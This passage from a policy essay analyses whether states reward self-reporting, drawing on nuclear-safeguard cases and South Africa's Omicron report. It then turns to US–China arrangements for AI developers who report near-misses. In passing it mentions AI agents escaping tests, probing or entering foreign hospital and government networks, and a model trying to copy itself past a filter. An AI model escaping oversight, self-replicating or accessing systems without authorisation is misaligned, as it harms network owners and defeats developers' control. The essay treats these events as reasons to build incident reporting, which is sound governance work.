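Other states did not reward South Africa for confessing promptly. It reported within days and lost its tourists, whereas South Korea admitted its plutonium experiment 22 years late, after inspectors had found traces, and received only a statement of concern.

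Egypt's case also suggests that a state did not have to report promptly to be treated leniently. In 2004 the IAEA noticed published documents that pointed to nuclear work Egypt had not declared. According to Goldschmidt, the undeclared material included 67 kilograms of a uranium compound and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, and some undeclared experiments continued until 2003. Egypt had not come forward first, but in 2005 the Board treated it much like South Korea, making no finding of noncompliance and no referral.

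The seriousness of the breach explains South Korea's treatment reasonably well, but not Libya's. Libya had weapon designs, while inspectors in Iran had found no proof of a weapons program by 2006. Yet the Security Council praised Libya and sanctioned Iran.

Relations with the United States explain only some of these cases. They fit South Korea and Egypt, which were allies, and Iran, which was an adversary. But Libya had been an adversary too, Washington apparently favored referring South Korea, and South Africa's friendly relations with Britain, the EU and the United States did not prevent the bans. Political interests clearly mattered, since Goldschmidt says that they dominated the decision on South Korea. But these seem to have been interests of the moment, such as keeping the talks with North Korea going, which a state can't easily predict when it decides whether to confess.

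A better explanation is that states reacted to the danger that remained after the disclosure. The table compares the cases on this point.

| State | Who revealed the matter | Danger that remained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Partly South Korea, partly inspectors | Little; no sign that experiments continued | Statement of concern |
| Egypt | IAEA, from published documents | Apparently little | Statement, no referral |
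| Libya | Libya, after secret talks | Little; program dismantled | Referral for information, then rewards |
| Iran | An opposition group, then inspectors | High; Iran kept its enrichment program | Reprieve while enrichment was suspended, then referral |
| South Africa | South Africa | High; the virus was spreading | Travel bans |

Iran's history supports this explanation best because it shows a change over time. The past breaches were the same in November 2003 and September 2005, but the Board became harsher after Iran restarted suspended work. On this view, a confession helps mainly by letting other states check that the danger has ended. When the danger continues, as it did with Omicron, other states use the report to protect themselves, which hurts the reporting state whether or not they mean to punish it.

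The explanation was fitted to the cases after their outcomes were known, and there are so few cases that several other explanations could fit equally well. Libya both confessed and disarmed, so nobody can tell how the Council would have treated a confession without disarmament. The nuclear decisions also came from one board within little more than two years, so the earlier ones probably influenced the later ones.

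These cases are also unrepresentative, because they are famous for the dramatic events that followed. States routinely notify WHO of outbreaks that lead to no travel bans, so Omicron exaggerates the usual harm from reporting. Cases in which a state successfully kept a secret are missing altogether. The evidence can show that confession does not reliably protect a state and that other states sometimes reward it generously, but not how often either happens, or whether any government has stayed silent because of what happened to Libya or South Africa.

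None of the states could rely on a written promise of lenient treatment. The IAEA's statute doesn't provide for leniency toward states that report themselves, and the Board decided case by case how to word its findings. As a partial remedy, Goldschmidt proposed that any report by the IAEA's director general on a particular state's breaches count as a report of noncompliance unless the director general stated otherwise in it. The Board would report cooperative states to the Security Council for information only. He wanted the Board to apply this retroactively to South Korea and Egypt. States would then know they could confess without automatically facing sanctions, and Iran would have had less reason to complain of selective treatment.

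This remedy would work for a state that has corrected a past breach, but a state in South Africa's position has committed no breach and needs protection from the cost of other countries' precautions. Those countries are unlikely to give up the right to close their borders in an emergency, so compensation may be more realistic than a ban on travel restrictions. A fund could pay a reporting state automatically when others closed their borders to it. The first losses claimed by South Africa's tourism industry would have been a small expense for the governments that imposed the bans, though the full cost to the region was certainly larger.

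## Whether states would protect a rival's developers

A government that promises not to punish a developer for reporting binds only itself. Frontier developers operate in many countries, and an agent that escapes a test in California may reach a server in Australia. If Australian officials obtain the developer's report, they can act on it even if the US government has promised not to punish the developer.

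Allies can solve much of this problem by agreeing in advance how to treat each other's reports. But the United States and China compete over AI, so each has reasons to misuse what the other reveals.

### One report, four authorities

OpenAI dealt with authorities from several governments at once in 2026, and no authority could have protected it from the others. The FTC was investigating it, California's attorney general had subpoenaed it, Australia's parliament was examining the Medicare breach, and the company had notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack.

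In the running example, reporting a near-miss costs the developer $6 million, including a $3 million penalty, and hiding it costs $4 million on average. Suppose four authorities each impose a quarter of the penalty, or $750,000.

| Who waives its share | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6m | Hide |
| US federal government | $5.25m | Hide |
| US federal government and California | $4.5m | Hide |
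| Both of these and the EU | $3.75m | Report |

The developer stays silent even if every American authority forgives it. Australia's share is the only one small enough for the developer to ignore once the other three have made their promises.

American courts have solved part of this problem domestically. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court held that if a U.S. state compels a witness to testify under immunity, federal prosecutors may not use the testimony or evidence derived from it. But in *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Court refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to fear of foreign prosecution. The Justice Department had questioned Aloyzas Balsys, an American resident, about his activities during the Second World War, and he feared that Lithuania or Israel would charge him. An engineer who testifies about an AI agent's break-in could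 face the same risk of foreign prosecution. The company that employs her has no privilege against self-incrimination in the United States, so *Murphy* does not protect it.

Suppose a Chinese developer's agent tries and fails to enter an American hospital's network. The developer tells Chinese officials, who warn American officials. Even if the Chinese government has promised the company leniency, American officials could fine its US subsidiary or cut off its supply of chips. An American developer whose agent had probed a Chinese power company would have similar worries about the Chinese government. Neither company could count on the other country's courts to hold their own government to a promise of leniency in a matter of national security.

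### Promises not to use another side's confession

Competition authorities have the same difficulty when a cartel operates in several countries. The European Commission and the EU's national authorities have worked as a network since 2004, but a confession to one doesn't count as a confession to the rest. In 2007 DHL confessed to the Commission about a cartel in freight forwarding, and a few weeks later it filed a shorter application in Italy. The Italian authority decided that this application had left out road freight, so it gave immunity for that part of the cartel to Schenker, which had applied months after DHL, and fined DHL at a reduced rate. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that the applications to the Commission and to Italy were legally independent.

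The network does, however, restrict what its members may do with each other's information. Its 2004 rules work as follows:

1. An authority that opens a case after a confession tells the other members. They may not use this notice to start their own investigations, although they can act on what they learn elsewhere.
2. The authority may pass on the confession itself only if the company consents, apart from a few exceptions.
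3. One exception applies if the receiving authority promises in writing not to penalize the company or its employees using the confession or anything else it obtains afterwards. The company gets a copy of the promise.

The written promise gives more protection than derivative-use immunity because it also covers independent evidence obtained later. Suppose an American agency sent a developer's report to an Australian one on these terms on June 3. The Australian agency could still use logs it had obtained on June 2 to fine the developer, but not logs a whistleblower handed over on June 4. Nobody would have to trace where the later logs came from, which is the hardest part of a dispute under *Kastigar*. But the Australian agency would give up a case it might have built without the report.

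Members accept this because they trust each other a great deal. They all enforce the same EU competition law, and the same court has the final say on what it means. Each national authority signed a statement that it would respect the rules, which the company could show a judge if the authority broke them. The United States and Australia could copy most of this by treaty. The United States and China have no common court, so a written promise between them would be only as reliable as the government that made it.

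Outside the EU, competition authorities usually rely on waivers, in which a company that has confessed in two countries permits their authorities to discuss its case. A procedural waiver lets them discuss matters such as timing, so that they can raid the other cartel members on the same day. A full waiver also lets them share the substance of the confession. Without a waiver, the US Justice Department's policy is to keep a leniency applicant's information from foreign authorities.

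A waiver lets the company choose what the authorities share. An AI developer could let its regulator tell Australia which server the agent had tried to reach but not how the filter worked. The company still has to trust both authorities to respect those limits and not to treat a refusal as a lack of cooperation. Cartel members often sign waivers because they have already applied for leniency in both countries, but a developer would gain little by waiving confidentiality toward a government that had offered it nothing.

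A third precedent, from criminal law, is the mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets prosecutors in one country obtain evidence from another. American treaties typically let the supplying country limit the evidence's use to the case named in the request. If American prosecutors get Swiss bank records for a drug case, for example, they generally cannot use them in an ordinary tax case. The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001.

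These treaties mostly cover evidence that a country has requested, whereas a near-miss report would be volunteered. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000) also lets a country volunteer information and limit its use. The recipient must respect those limits, but it may disclose anything that helps to clear an accused person. The United States and China are both parties, so they have already accepted this principle for organized crime.

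Such treaties give a private company little direct protection. American ones usually bar defendants from excluding evidence on the ground that a government broke the treaty, so the developer would need its own government to complain. A government's main reason to comply is that it will want evidence from the other country again. That reason is strong for countries whose prosecutors help each other every week, but weaker for rivals that cooperate on few cases.

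### What a rival can do besides fining

All these precedents restrict how courts and regulators use information. A rival government can use a report in many other ways, most of which leave no legal record.

| Use of the report | Whether a legal promise can restrain it |
|---|---|
| Sanctions or a place on a trade blacklist | Partly; the government can usually give another national-security reason |
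| Tighter export controls | Hardly; they often apply to a whole country and have several motives |
| Propaganda | Partly; a confidentiality clause forbids an official statement, but an anonymous leak is hard to prove |
| Copying the capability | No, once engineers have read the report |
| Attacking the developer through the weakness it reported | No; the developer has to repair the weakness first |
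| Alleging that the reporter's government broke a treaty | Yes, if the treaty bars the report as proof; the rival can still look for other evidence |

Events in November 2026 show why promises about trade measures would be hard to enforce. The US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and a dispute within the administration over a firm it had not put on a trade blacklist. None of this concerned incident reports, but if a Chinese developer had reported an alarming near-miss that month, Beijing could not have known whether the report had influenced the new rules.

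Some trade measures would also be reasonable precautions, as some travel limits were after Omicron emerged. A government that learned of a dangerous model abroad might restrict its use, and no state is likely to promise not to.

Developers probably fear most that a rival would use their reports to copy their work. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. A competitor may learn from a detailed report which abilities to train for. Leaving out the training methods would help, but it would make it harder for other developers to judge whether their own models could do the same.

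### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have the beginnings of a system for exchanging reports. They agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

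Both governments announced the result after Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) refers to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a similar one-sentence description. Neither announcement limits what a government may do with a notice from the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

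Basic terms are also undefined. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither threshold would cover an attempt that a filter stopped inside the developer's own network.

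Progress since September has been slow. On November 10 Bessent again described a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was operating. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In its summary of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. Early accounts gave no indication that the channel had opened or that the two sides had settled its terms.

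Even without protection for the reporter, the channel could still be useful for one kind of event. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government in that position has a strong reason to report quickly, since silence could bring retaliation. It would probably have to share some of the agent's logs to be believed, but those are what a competitor would most like to see. A near-miss inside a developer's own network would not alarm another government, so there would not be the same reason to report it.

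### The reciprocity argument

Rivals sometimes keep promises that no court can enforce, because each expects to need the other again. Supporters of a US–China exchange could argue that each government would refrain from misusing the other's reports in order to keep receiving them. The argument has four premises:

- **Detection:** each government would notice if the other misused a report.
- **Verification:** each could tell whether the other was reporting its own near-misses.
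- **Equal exposure:** both would reveal about as much as they learned.
- **Continuity:** both expect the exchange to last.

Suppose two governments send each other one report per round. The recipient gains 3 points from each report because its developers can check for the same weakness, and the sender loses 1 point through embarrassment and lost secrecy. The recipient can gain another 4 points by exploiting the report, for example by copying the technology, but the other government then stops reporting and the exchange ends.

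| Choice | Points this round | Points in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Use the report only for safety | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Exploit it | 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 | 0 |

Write *d* for the chance that the exchange survives from one round to the next if nobody exploits a report. The later rounds are then worth 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) points in all. Exploitation gains 4 points, so restraint is better when

2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) > 4,

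which is true when *d* is above two-thirds. If *d* is 90%, the later rounds are worth 18 points, and restraint is easily the better choice.

This calculation assumes that the victim always notices when a report is exploited. With *d* at 90%, a state gains overall by exploiting a report if the chance of being noticed is below 4 ÷ 18, or about 22%. The victim is certain to notice a fine or a public accusation. Copying is much harder to detect, because a rival that produces a similar capability a year later can claim to have developed it alone. Reciprocity therefore deters public uses of a report better than secret ones.

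**Verification.** A government can also cheat by keeping its own near-misses to itself while still reading the other's reports. This saves only 1 point per round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%. Exposure may be that unlikely, since near-misses leave few traces outside a developer's network. Spies might discover the cheating, but a government that complained would risk revealing its source.

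Officials may also fail to report a near-miss because their developers never told them about it. Under California's current law, for example, a developer need not report most near-misses to the state, let alone to the federal government. A rival can't tell an uninformed government from a dishonest one, and might end the exchange over a near-miss the other government didn't know about. Both countries would need domestic reporting duties, and a way to enforce them, before either could interpret the other's silence.

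**Equal exposure.** Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The country with the more advanced models would probably have more near-misses to report, and its rival would learn more from each report. If the United States had to send two reports for each one it received, it would gain only 3 − 2 = 1 point per round, and restraint would be better for it only if *d* were above 80%. If it had to send three, it would gain nothing from an honest exchange.

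The imbalance may be smaller than this suggests. The developers behind the 2026 incidents described earlier were all American, and Chinese engineers can already read the published accounts. The United States would reveal less by sharing near-misses if it has already published the worse events. But China would then have less reason to share its own reports in exchange for American ones.

The exchange currently depends on Trump and Xi, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

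If both governments expected the exchange of reports to end on a particular day, a government that received a report in the final round would lose nothing by exploiting it, so neither would send one in that round. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier round, and neither government would send any reports at all.

This would not happen if the next president were reasonably likely to keep the exchange going. An exchange that outlasted the handover and then survived at the same 90% rate would be worth 20 points from the handover onwards, so a chance above one in five of outlasting it would outweigh the 4 points from exploitation. This assumes that an outgoing president values benefits that arrive under a successor, perhaps one from the other party.

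The exchange could also end before 2029. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks could too. Triolo thinks that an incident channel could remain useful even in tense periods but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

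Continuity is probably the easiest of the four premises to improve, since the two governments could have technical staff who stay when leaders change run the channel. Verification is the weakest premise for near-misses. Reciprocity gives a government a fairly good reason not to fine or denounce a rival's developer over a report, but little reason to disclose an event the rival would never have discovered.

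### Red lines without a self-report clause

A treaty could make the promise more durable, but two prominent international texts on AI do not include such a promise. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement presented at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement. It does not propose leniency for a state that reports a breach. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, asks its parties to exchange information about risks but does not limit the use of that information against the party that supplies it. Less prominent treaty drafts may contain a self-reporting clause.

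Negotiators who wanted a safe-harbor clause could start from the EU network's written promise. If a state reported that a filter had stopped a model from copying itself, the clause would treat the report as evidence of compliance, because the forbidden act had not happened. If the copying had succeeded, the other parties could agree to impose no penalties for 30 days while inspectors checked that the state had shut down the copies. During that time, they would keep the right to protect their own networks. The clause would cover penalties on the developer as well as its government, since a developer that expected a foreign trade ban would have a reason to hide the incident from its own government.

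Such a clause would resemble the IAEA Board's treatment of South Korea and Libya, except that a state would know the terms before it confessed. The clause would also depend on inspectors, and no international body currently has the authority to inspect frontier developers.

### Three routes across a border

Developers could avoid some of these problems if a rival government never received their reports in full.

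| Route | What the rival learns | What protects the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral recipient | Whatever the recipient passes on | The recipient cannot impose penalties | Rivals must agree on a body and trust its staff |
| Anonymized reports | The technique and the control that failed | The rival may not be able to identify the source | There are few possible sources |
| The developer's own government | Nothing, unless that government forwards a warning | Domestic law | The government may keep the warning for itself |

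NASA's role in aviation shows that a neutral recipient can work within one country, and the nuclear industry has an international equivalent. Operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and its members exchange confidential accounts of mishaps. But AI developers would give up more by sharing such accounts, because a power company in Ohio does not compete for customers with one in Guangdong, and a report about a faulty valve has little military value.

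The two governments would also struggle to agree on who should receive the reports. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but an American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. National AI safety institutes might be more acceptable, because they have technical staff and generally cannot punish developers. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, warns that enforcement duties would damage the institutes' relations with developers. But the institutes are part of their governments, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to consider an American one neutral.

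The same discussion led to a recommendation that trusted intermediaries pass on anonymized or combined information about incidents and near-misses. But with so few frontier developers, one technical detail might still identify the source. The intermediary could wait for several similar reports and publish a combined warning, but this would delay urgent warnings.

Reporting only to the developer's own government gives the strongest legal protection, because that government can bind its own regulators and, with the right statute, its courts. Suppose federal and Californian authorities both waive their shares of the penalty in the four-authority example. Reporting then costs $3 million in lawsuits and publicity, plus $1.5 million in foreign penalties if the EU and Australia find out. The developer now does better by reporting, even without a promise from the EU, if it thinks the chance of a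 leak to those two is below two-thirds.

The government might keep a useful warning secret. Intelligence agencies already withhold some of the software flaws they discover so they can use them against other countries. An official who learned that a common filter fails against a certain kind of AI agent might see an advantage in not telling a rival whose developers use it. If a Chinese agent then escaped through the filter onto American networks, the secrecy would have harmed the United States.

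The most workable arrangement combines this route with anonymized warnings. A developer would report in full to its own government under domestic protection, and the government would send the other side a short notice through the incident channel. The notice would describe the failed control and how to test for it, without naming the company or explaining how it trained the model. The rival would get much of the safety benefit but little information it could use to punish the developer or copy its work. Each country could keep its own reporting law, which fits The Future Society's recommendation that governments aim to connect their systems without making them identical. However, those systems often don't exist. The World Internet Conference lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

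If an agent reached a foreign system, the developer's government would have to identify the developer, because an anonymized notice would not be enough. Australia, for example, needed to know whose agent had entered its Medicare portal, and when, while it still had the logs to investigate. The developer would also have to accept whatever penalties the other country's law imposed.
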